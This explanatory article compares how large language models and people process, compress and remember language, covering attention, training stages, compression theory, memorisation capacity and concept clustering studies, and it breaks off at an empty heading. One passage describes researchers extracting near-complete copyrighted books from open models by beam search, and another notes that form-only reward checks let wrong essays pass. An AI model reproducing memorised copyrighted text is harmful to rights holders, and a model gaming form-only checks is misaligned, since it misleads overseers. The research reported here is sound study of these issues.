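# How large language models process and compress information differently from people while sounding human

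## How language models and people turn input into meaning

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and readers often cannot tell their writing from a person's. But a model learns language mostly from stored text, which it processes as numbers, while a child hears speech among people and objects. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have begun to compare the two, asking whether a model groups concepts as people do, what information it keeps from a passage and which steps lead to its answers. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviewed recent experiments and concluded that models equal or surpass people on many language tasks but process language quite differently. How far this conclusion holds depends a good deal on which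 model researchers test and what kind of similarity they look for.

### One sentence through a model

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "So long and thanks for" as an example. A program first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split more often; the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words but becomes 27 tokens. The program splits text using a fixed vocabulary, without considering meaning, which contributes to some errors that people wouldn't make.

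The model replaces each token's index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token inside the network. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup". At this point the embedding is static, meaning a token has the same list in every sentence.

That is not enough for a word like "it". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". In one, "it" is the chicken, and in the other the road. To bring such context in, the model uses an operation called attention (the name is a metaphor for some arithmetic). From each token's list it computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token with the key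 of every token up to that point, which gives one score per token, and converts the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1. The result for position i is a weighted sum of the values v:

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, over all positions j ≤ i

At "it", the tokens "chicken" and "road" would both get large weights. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, each with its own learned numbers, and then applies a small network to every position separately. A model stacks 12 to 96 layers, or more. The output at each position is a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that now depends on the surrounding words.

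Chat models such as GPT and Llama are decoders, which process text from left to right, so no position can use information from a later one. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a decoder computes its state for "it" before processing "tired". That state may therefore reflect both the chicken and the road, and only later positions can resolve which one "it" refers to. An encoder such as BERT, an older type of model that represents text but does not write it, uses the words on both sides of each position. This difference matters for comparisons with people because many studies of "language models" used encoders.

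After the last layer, the decoder turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the most probable tokens after "So long and thanks for" are "all" (.44), "the" (.33), "your" (.15) and "that" (.08). A sampling program then picks either the most probable token or, depending on a setting called temperature, sometimes a less probable one. It adds that token to the text, and the model processes the longer text, here "So long and thanks for all". This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. This is the standard design, though companies publish little about how their commercial models work internally.

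### What the training rewards

The embeddings and the attention weights come from pretraining. The model receives running text, computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm compares them with the token that actually came next. It then changes the network's internal numbers a little so that the right token would have been more probable. The measure of error is surprisal, how unexpected a word is in its context:

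surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

If "all" has probability .44, its surprisal is 1.18 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Pretraining does nothing but lower the model's average surprisal over an enormous amount of text. The model acquires knowledge because knowledge helps it predict that text. A model that has learned that roses and peonies are flowers will better predict what follows "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by". It may also learn to expect "he" after "The professor said that" in the same way. The objective doesn't distinguish between a fact, a turn of phrase and a prejudice, as long as each makes the text easier to predict.

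A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity. Developers address this with further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but it trains on example instructions with responses, and only its predictions of the response count. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred by a human or another model and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response can be false. In one pair from a well-known dataset, the prompt is whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the preferred answer is that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the US.

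The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned stand-in for human preferences with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic rule-based verifier. For a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer and rewards the model if it is right. Models also learn at this stage to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. For some tasks the program checks only form, such as whether an essay on aluminium cans contains the word "waste" and runs to more than 30 sentences, so an essay that is wrong throughout could still pass.

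These later stages use much less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, a model whose developers published their training data, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pretraining stage and 45 billion for post-training, less than one per cent as much. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the training sequence then branched, turning one Olmo 3 base model into both an ordinary assistant and a "thinking" version, each with its own preference training and its own round of checkable tasks. A result found in one version may therefore not hold for the other.

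Post-training also shapes much of the assistant's manner. The example responses use the first person ("I'm sorry, but"), and so do the preferred ones, including one in which the assistant declines to impersonate a parent because it is "not comfortable" doing so. In a chat, the software puts a hidden system prompt before the user's words, typically describing the model as a helpful assistant. Some companies also train for personality. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes Anthropic on a training stage it introduced with its Claude 3 models in 2024 to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

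In its *persona selection model* post, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to be warm and conversational, but it doubts that this fully explains why Claude sounds human, because human-like behaviour appears to be the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters in order to predict text written by and about people, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They survey supporting evidence, but this is a theory from Anthropic researchers, and other accounts may fit too. On either account, the model's "I" comes from human writing and training examples, so it is poor evidence of what happens inside the model.

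### What people learn from

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) stress that human judgement starts from sight, hearing, the sense of one's own body, faces and tones of voice, in a situation shared with other people. A model starts from a sequence of symbols. Researchers call the link between a word and perception, action or social experience grounding, and on this view a model has it only second-hand. Many current models also accept images and sound, but Quattrociocchi et al. reply that a system that receives encoded pictures still does not explore or handle anything. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, and they leave open how much of meaning depends on exploring and handling things.

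People may learn the meanings of many words from text alone. Young American adults know between 30,000 and 100,000 words, which means learning seven to ten a day through childhood, and Jurafsky and Martin cite research that traces most of this growth to reading. A reader who sees "difficult" where "hard" usually appears can work out what it means without being shown an example. The idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings dates to the 1950s, and it explains why training language models on text works.

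Language models train on far more words than children encounter. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3.1 405B trained on over 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) used parents' vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months to fit a statistical model in which the odds that a child produces a given word grow with age to the power κ. If κ were 1, every exposure would count the same at any age. For the children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, so later exposures counted for more. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, then learn "ibex" a few years later from a handful of mentions.

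Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed around 1. The two measurements capture slightly different things, since the children's relies on parents' reports of their speech and the models' on falling surprisal. Frank also acknowledges that larger models may come to learn new words quickly from context. He suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing mature and the words they already know help them work out new ones.

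In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained the same small GPT-2 on transcripts from head-mounted cameras in 20 families. With all the transcripts, it picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, but it stayed at 50 per cent on a test of everyday world knowledge. The transcripts came to only 2.8 million tokens, and models trained on up to 200 million words of synthetic children's dialogues improved more on meaning, also without seeing anything. The quantity and kind of text clearly matter, and this design cannot show how much of the remaining weakness in meaning comes from not perceiving the setting in which people spoke.

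People consider some members of a category better examples than others. Most would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, although both are birds. Psychologists call this typicality, and Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s made it central to the study of concepts. A dictionary definition does not predict it, since a penguin has feathers and lays eggs like any other bird. Pretraining does not require a model to rank robins above penguins either, so if a model does, the ranking must come from how people write about birds.

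### Three things that "compression" can mean

Compression is describing something with fewer bits, so the claim that models compress differently from people means little until someone specifies what is being described.

Compression can apply to the training text, where it is closely tied to prediction. If sender and receiver both have the model, "all" in the example takes about 1.18 bits to transmit, and text with low average surprisal makes a small file. People also use "compression" more loosely to describe how a network's fixed set of numbers represents a far larger body of text. How much those numbers can store is a separate research question.

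A set of concepts can also be a form of compression. Grouping robins, penguins and thousands of other species under "bird" saves effort but loses detail. A mind or a model could use broader or narrower categories, and file size doesn't show which it uses.

Someone who has just read a page usually remembers the gist but soon forgets the wording. A standard decoder stores internal states for every token in its context and can use all of them each time it computes a new token. These states are lost when the conversation ends, because the conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The same model may therefore have compressed its training text heavily and still retain the text in its context almost whole, which is close to the reverse of what a human reader does.

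### Output, representation and process

The word "alike" is also ambiguous. A model and a person can be alike in output, giving the same answers, ratings or sentences. They can be alike in representation, with internal states that reflect the same distinctions, such as a robin being closer to a sparrow than to a penguin. They can also be alike in process, taking the same steps from the input to the answer. A pupil who has memorised that seven times eight is 56 and a pupil who adds up eight sevens write down the same number, so you can't tell from the answer which method each pupil used.

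Fluent writing cannot settle whether a language model processes language as people do, because training optimises for such writing and scores only the model's output. Any internal process that produces the same probabilities gets the same score, whether or not it resembles human processing. The model's processing could still be human-like, since that could be a good way to predict human text.

A language model's answers can fail to reflect information that its internal states contain. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six openly available models German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written them. He compared their answers with the results of probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a model's internal states. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ordered the texts the wrong way round. Post-training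 made the answers worse on average. It had the opposite effect when the models were asked whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes could read off the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use it in their answers, and post-training corrected this. Judging by the answers alone, a researcher would have concluded that those base models lacked the information.

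The study is a single-author preprint, and a successful probe shows that information is present but not that it has a human form, since simple word statistics could also distinguish the German texts. Still, the result counts against the strongest claim by Quattrociocchi and his co-authors, that language models do not track truth at all, because Laubrock's models contained information about whether a statement they were given was true. The result does not show whether that information affects what a model writes when it is not given a statement to assess.

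Models and people can also produce similar output while processing the input differently. Lappin reports that he and his colleagues asked people and models to rate how natural sentences sound. With no picture shown, GPT-4o ranked the sentences much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. When an image came before each sentence, people's ratings hardly changed, but the models' ratings shifted towards the middle of the scale, as people's do when they have just read another text. The researchers suspect that people set the image aside, while a model processes it together with everything else in its context. This explanation is a guess based on the ratings, and testing it would require measurements inside the model.

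## What theory says about prediction, compression and memory

Any program that gives probabilities for the next word can also compress text. This follows from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. A model's total surprisal on a text almost exactly determines the length of the compressed file, so pretraining, which lowers average surprisal, also makes the model a better compressor. How much of its training text the model stores is a separate question, and the amount differs a good deal from how much people remember of what they read and hear.

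### From probabilities to a file

The usual method is arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s and turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose a text has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each computed from the words before it. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the words in the vocabulary, in proportion to their probabilities. The first word gets half, say the upper half, from 0.5 to 1. The coder then divides that half in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second word. The second word gets a quarter of it, say the lowest quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625. The third word gets an eighth of that quarter, say the top eighth, from 0.609375 to 0.625.

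The final interval is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, so six binary digits can identify it, in this case 100111. The 1 selects the upper half of the line, 00 the lowest quarter of that half, and 111 the top eighth of that quarter. The three words therefore take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, the sum of their surprisals. A receiver with the same model can divide the line the same way and, at each step, see which word's share contains the number. Real probabilities are rarely such convenient fractions, but the coder rounds only at the end, so a whole text takes at most about two bits more than its total surprisal. A worse model produces a longer file. If it had given each of these words a probability of 1/16, they would have taken 12 bits.

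A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a certain letter makes a compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 1/8. Even gzip, a standard compression program with no built-in information about language, can therefore generate text, though poorly.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured how well the language models of the time compressed data. The largest, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip and 23 per cent for the stronger LZMA2. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, yet it also compressed small patches of photographs to 48 per cent according to the results table, or 43.4 per cent according to the abstract. PNG, a format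 designed for images, reached 58.5 per cent at best. The researchers attribute this to the model adapting to the data in its context. Compression generally improved as the model processed more of each 2,048-byte piece, although its parameters did not change.

These percentages leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending one gigabyte of Wikipedia this way would mean sending 140 times the original. A network with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia text, compressed the gigabyte to 17.7 per cent of its original size, with the network included. However, it made photographs more than twice as large.

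The compressed file is lossless (the receiver recovers every character) because the coder uses extra bits wherever the model predicts badly. Without the coder, nothing corrects the model's bad predictions.

### How much a model can store

It is tempting to test a model's memory by checking whether it can reproduce a training text. But a model that answers 2¹⁰⁰ correctly may have worked out the number without having encountered it in training. To separate the two cases, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compared the model under test with a reference model, which stands for what a network could know from general patterns alone. With H for the length of the shortest description of a text x, in bits, they define:

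memorisation of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

They estimate both lengths from surprisal. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the tested model needs 50, the tested model has memorised 150 bits of it. If both need 50, the sentence was predictable, and the saving counts as generalisation.

To find the upper limit on how much a network can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As they added strings, the total that a network memorised rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, which is about 35,700 strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter.

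The paper's main estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average in its results table is 3.51 for networks that store each parameter in 16 bits and 3.83 for those that use 32, so doubling the precision added little capacity. Individual networks ranged from 2.86 to 4.23. The method gives a lower bound, since longer or better training might enable the networks to store more. An earlier estimate that the paper cites, from a different method, was about 2 bits. The 3.6-bit figure seems reliable as an order of magnitude for networks of this design, but it isn't a constant.

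At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 25.2 billion bits, or about 3.15 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network trained on random strings had around 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues put the 15 trillion training tokens of a recent Llama model at about 7 terabytes, more than 2,000 times that capacity. That figure looks too low, since it allows less than half a byte per token. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay by the Princeton researcher Conklin, puts such training sets at tens of terabytes. But even if 7 terabytes were right and good compression shrank the text tenfold, the remaining 700 gigabytes would be over 200 times what the model could hold.

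A model of this size must therefore lose most of the wording. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web pages, their networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting passages outside the training set. The researchers theorise that a network without room for every example has to use the same parameters for what several examples have in common.

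### Books that models reproduce almost word for word

The capacity limit doesn't prevent a model from storing particular texts whole. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so 3.15 gigabytes would hold more than 11,000 books of that length without any compression. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their web pages, and with enough of this text, their networks completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Ordinary training data contain many copies and quotations of popular books, so models can complete passages from those books much more often than unseen ones.

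In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least one in a thousand. This threshold is strict, because even 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only about 0.5 per cent. Any continuation that meets it could be compressed to about 10 bits or fewer using the model's probabilities, which is at most a fifth of a bit per token.

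As a check, the researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, after the training data of the Llama 3.1 models ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. The positive results are therefore hard to explain as lucky guesses or ordinary skill at writing English.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, but the amount it had memorised varied so much between books that an average would have hidden the difference. It had memorised practically all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, although only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled at random from the large book collection in its training data passed the test. In the first *Harry Potter* book, 91 per cent of the text lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts, compared with 0.4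 per cent in *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection.

Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover *Harry Potter* in a single run. They started Llama 3.1 70B with six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it keep extending its own text, using a search that follows several continuations at once and favours the most probable. Their program supplied the chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with a Llama 3 70B model from the book's first 500 tokens. They also found that recovery rates were higher for more popular books, which fits the idea that models memorise text best when it is repeated in their training data.

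Tests that demand an exact match also miss some recall. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model had zero probability of producing a passage's exact wording under the test's settings, but a 0.86 probability of producing a version within five small edits of it. In the same paper, larger Llama 2 models generally recalled more than smaller ones. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial models from 2025 also reproduced long, nearly exact passages from books, though most attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less.

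A language model's long-term memory for text varies. It may retain only general patterns from one book and nearly every sentence of another, depending on the model, its training and probably how often the text was repeated. People also memorize prayers, lyrics and speeches through repetition, but they differ from language models in what happens to the text they don't memorize and how soon it happens.

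### What people keep from a sentence

People forget the exact wording of speech within seconds, even while they are following what someone says. In an experiment from the 1960s, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard one test sentence and judged whether it was identical to one in the passage or slightly different. Some changes altered the meaning, while others affected only the form, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. When the test came immediately after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage, less than a minute of speech, they were close to guessing on changes of form but still noticed most changes of meaning. Later work found that some traces of wording last much longer.

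People also combine what they have heard. In a classic experiment by Bransford and Franks (1971), summarised by Psychology Software Tools, participants heard sentences that each expressed part of a larger idea, such as "The ants were in the kitchen" and "The jelly was sweet", scattered among sentences on other subjects. Later, they could not tell which of the sentences about the ants they had heard. They were most confident about recognising a sentence they had never heard, which expressed the whole idea: "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table." They reliably rejected sentences that mixed parts of different ideas, so they remembered what had happened but not how it was worded.

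One influential theory holds that sounds fade from memory almost at once while new ones keep arriving, so a listener must quickly turn sounds into words and words into larger units, or lose them. Psycholinguists call this the now-or-never bottleneck. In the 28 published commentaries on the paper that proposed it, some researchers argued that listeners can hold on to details of sound for longer than the theory allows. The experiments on wording show what people retain, not why, so their results don't depend on whether the theory is right.

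A decoder doesn't face this pressure because it keeps its internal states for everything in its context window, the text it can use at once. The Chinchilla and Llama 2 models in the 2023 compression study had windows of 2,048 tokens, and many current models accept hundreds of thousands. In the listening experiment, a model with the passage in its context could compare the test sentence with the original word for word. People can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once, so they group longer material into meaningful units.

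For this reason, a context window is more like a page that stays open in front of a reader than like human working memory. A model can still miss something on the page, because attention may give little weight to a token's states even when they matter. When the context filled up in the *Harry Potter* experiment, the program dropped the oldest tokens. A person who forgets the wording of an earlier chapter usually still knows what happened in it, but a model that loses the text from its context keeps neither the wording nor the gist, except for what its parameters already contain or what later text repeats.

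### A child's share of words

What a learner can do with language also depends on how much of it is available. The BabyLM competition, which estimates that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, limits models to a similar amount of training text.

The capacity argument gives a different result at that scale. A hundred million English words take up about 600 megabytes, and a very good compressor might reduce them to 60. By the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, can store about 56 megabytes, so a childhood's worth of words would roughly fill it. The 2.8 million tokens of family transcripts that Feng, Tan and Frank used would fit about ten times over, even with no compression beyond numbering the tokens. A small model with so little text can lower its training surprisal a lot by memorizing, while a large model trained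 on trillions of tokens must rely much more on general patterns.

This may partly explain why their models remained at chance on everyday knowledge. That is only an inference from the sizes, and the transcripts may also have contained too little of that knowledge to learn. Children move beyond rote learning and start to generalise from an amount of speech that a modest network could almost store. In Frank's data, they also learned more from each new exposure to a word as they grew older. Giving a model the same number of words as a child therefore doesn't give it the same learning problem.

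### Is better compression understanding?

Some researchers think compression is more than a useful way to describe training. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, launched a prize in 2006 for "compressing human knowledge", which supplied the Wikipedia file used in that study. The reasoning is that a program can save some bits by learning spelling and common phrases. To save more, it must use grammar and then facts, because someone who knows the capital of France can predict the end of many sentences about it. If every remaining regularity offers a saving, a program that keeps compressing new text better must keep learning more about what the text describes.

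Conklin also argues that forgetting can help a learner generalise. A lossless copy keeps every quirk of its source, so copies of two recordings of the same song may have almost no bits in common. If a lossy format discards the right detail, things that matter in the same way end up close together, and the system can apply what it learned about them to similar new cases. Conklin calls this "a fundamental principle of how we learn and understand the world" and gives an example from his own life, saying that he remembers old friends with a certain warmth but few of the conversations. On this view, the loss of wording in human memory and the limited capacity of a model are both useful because they force the learner to generalise.

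The book experiments show that good compression of a particular text is not enough. Llama 3.1 70B compresses the next 50 tokens of *Harry Potter* to one bit or less wherever it has a probability of 50 per cent or more of reproducing them, and it can do this by rote. Supporters of the compression view can accept this because their claim concerns new text. Also, if the model's size counts as part of the compressed file, storing a book in the parameters saves nothing. These two conditions make the claim much more plausible, but also harder to test on commercial models. Their training text is mostly secret, so nobody outside the company can be sure that a passage is new.

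Chinchilla compressed photographs better than PNG did, but when Delétang and colleagues gave it the left half of each row of an image and had it continue, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. They point out that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a model that compresses well will also continue well, because small errors add up as it builds on its own output. Arguably, 48 per cent is also not very good compression, and a model that understood photographs would do far better. We therefore learn little from the fact that a model beats a standard program. We would need to know how close it comes to the best possible compression, and nobody knows what that is for natural text or images.

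The more serious objection is that the model compresses text, not the world the text describes. Conklin, though he favours the compression view, points out that the internet holds a partial and noisy version of what people know and think, and that the training set is a biased sample of the internet. If a thousand pages repeat a mistake and ten correct it, the shortest file comes from a model that gives the mistake a higher probability than the correction. The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much an error matters. Predicting the wrong dose in a medical text may add only a few bits to the file, and a model can offset them by predicting punctuation slightly better.

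A model can still learn about the world from text. Text reflects the world, and a model that tracks which statements are true will often predict better, which may be why Laubrock could identify true statements from his models' internal states. People also get much of their knowledge from what others have written, mistakes included. But when a book says it is raining, a person can sometimes check, while pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the book. Better compression of new text is good evidence that a model has found more of the regularities in what people write. It is evidence of understanding the world only where the writing is reliable, which can't be determined from the size of the compressed file.

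## Measurements of how concepts are laid out inside models

Researchers study how a language model compresses concepts by examining its embeddings. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer, Jurafsky and colleagues (2026) did this for more than 40 models and concluded that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose finer shades of meaning. Research on colour words, however, has found that human categories come close to the best compression possible. These findings can both be true because the studies counted different things as errors.

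### Agreement on categories

The human data consist of 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. Most come from Eleanor Rosch's papers of 1973 and 1975, in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was, and from a 1978 paper by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. McCloskey and Glucksberg also asked people whether items belonged to a category. People disagreed about borderline cases, and some changed their answers when asked again. Human categories therefore have unclear boundaries, although the comparison with models assigns each item to a single category.

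The models range from Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, to decoders with 72 billion parameters. The researchers needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they used only openly available models, which excluded the commercial ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The researchers put each item into a short sentence, such as "This is a robin," and averaged the numbers for the item's tokens at each layer to get its embedding. They then sorted the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters with k-means, a standard program. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. K-means uses only the positions of the embeddings, so any match with the human categories comes from the model.

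To measure the match, the researchers used mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H is uncertainty in bits, or average surprisal. If four categories are equally common, identifying an item's category takes 2 bits. If knowing the item's cluster narrows the choice to two equally likely categories, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so clusters and categories share 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information. Even random clusters share a little information with the categories by chance. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the amount expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that 0 means the match is no better than chance and 1 means the groupings are identical.

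Each model's best layer typically scored about 0.55. BERT-large, an encoder, reached 0.60, although the largest decoder has over 200 times as many parameters. Choosing the best layer for each model inflates the scores slightly, but they are still far above chance.

At the input, before the models process context, agreement was much lower. On Rosch's 1975 items it was 0.27 for BERT-large and 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the gap between the two models probably comes from how they split words. Llama splits each item into 2.19 tokens on average and BERT into 1.65, and the numbers for part of a bird's name may have little to do with birds until later layers combine the parts. But Gemma 2 9B splits words as rarely as BERT does and reached only 0.16.

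Shani and colleagues take BERT's lead as a sign that understanding and generating language rely on different mechanisms. The lead could also come from the training task. BERT learned by filling in missing words, so its numbers at "robin" mainly have to describe that word, while a decoder's must help predict the next one. Encoders still led when the researchers compared model families with matched training data, so differences in the training text are an unlikely cause. But encoders and decoders differ in both design and training task, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

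Model size made no clear difference in English. When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models agreed better with the human categories. The researchers suggest that only the larger models had been trained on enough text in those languages.

They also tested 57 saved versions of one decoder, OLMo-7B, from training step 1,000 to step 557,000. Agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then more slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best agreement moved from 29 to 23, which the researchers interpret as the model developing more efficient encodings.

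The early phase was rapid compared with the whole training run. But the first saved version had already trained on about 4 billion tokens, some 40 times the number of words a child encounters by age 13, and had almost no human-like categories. By step 100,000, the model had trained on roughly 450 billion tokens.

### Better and worse examples

A model can group penguins with other birds without reflecting that people consider a robin a better example of a bird. To test for typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, point in the same direction, and near 0 when they are unrelated. They then used a rank correlation to compare the order of the items by similarity with their order in people's ratings, where 1 means the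 same order and 0 means no relation.

The table gives some of the results for Rosch's items. "Best layer" is the layer whose clusters best matched the human categories. Word2Vec has no layers.

| Model | 1973 items, input | 1973 items, best layer | 1975 items, input | 1975 items, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | – | 0.35 | – |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
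| BERT-large | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

At the input, most decoders' correlations with people's rankings were below 0.15. BERT-large reached 0.38, but that accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the rankings, and the correlation disappeared at the layer with the best categories. The 1973 set is so small that Gemma's correlation of 0.28 there was not statistically significant, whereas values below 0.1 were significant in the 1975 set. The general finding of weak correlations is therefore more reliable than any single number.

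Some details of the measurement are also unclear. The main text describes comparing each item with its category's name, but the results caption describes comparing it with the centre of the category's items. Low numbers in the human ratings mark good examples, so a positive correlation would strictly mean that the model's order was the reverse of people's. The researchers presumably reversed the scale first.

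The best results came from some of the simplest models. Word2Vec learns only which words occur near one another, so ordinary text evidently contains some information about typicality. The CLIP text encoder learned to match captions with images. Its score of 0.53 is only weak evidence that pictures help, because it did no better than Word2Vec on the 1975 items.

Larger models may contain the same information in a form that cosine similarity misses. Cosine similarity combines all the numbers in an embedding, so a small group of them could rank birds as people do without changing the result much. Laubrock's probes could identify true statements even in models that didn't use this information in their answers, and a probe might similarly detect typicality in larger models.

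People also had an advantage because they knew which category they were rating. Someone judging "bat" as a piece of sports equipment knows which meaning to consider, but the sentence "This is a bat." doesn't specify the meaning. Most of the items have only one or two meanings, so this can't explain all the results. Experiments that ask models to rate words directly avoid some of these problems.

### A score for categories

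The claim that models compress more efficiently comes from a separate measurement based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The rate is the number of bits in a description, and the distortion is the average error in reconstructing the original from it. Shorter descriptions generally mean more error, and the theory gives the lowest possible rate for each level of error. The researcher has to decide what counts as an error, because the theory doesn't specify it.

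Shani and colleagues score a set of categories as follows, with lower values being better:

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

X is an item and C is the category that contains it. If all items are equally likely, I(X;C) is the number of bits it takes to identify an item, minus the average number it still takes once you know the category. The distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. β is the weight given to distortion relative to bits, and the researchers set it to 1.

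Suppose each embedding were a single number and eight items lay at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, 13, forming two natural clusters. Identifying one item among eight takes 3 bits, and one among four takes 2, so knowing the cluster provides 1 bit. The centre of the lower cluster is 1.5, and the squared distances of its items from that centre are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The upper cluster has the same average. The score is therefore 1 + 1.25 = 2.25.

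If the items at 3 and 10 swap groups, the groups become 0, 1, 2, 10 and 3, 11, 12, 13. Naming the group still gives 1 bit, but the centres move to 3.25 and 9.75. The average squared distance rises to 15.69, so the score becomes 1 + 15.69 = 16.69.

A single category for everything would score 0 + 26.25, because it supplies no information and its centre is far from most items. Eight categories with one item each would score 3 + 0. Four neighbouring pairs would score 2 + 0.25 = 2.25, the same as the two natural clusters. With β = 2, the pairs would score better than the clusters, at 2.5 compared with 3.5. The choice of β therefore affects which categories score best, and no value is obviously right, because bits and squared distances have no common unit. If every distance were halved, the distortion would fall to a quarter, although the same items would still be neighbours.

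In the models' embeddings, k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters Shani and colleagues tried. The human categories also had higher cluster entropy, a measure of how varied their members are. They concluded that language models favour statistical compactness, while people keep looser categories that help them reason flexibly.

### Human categories in a model's space

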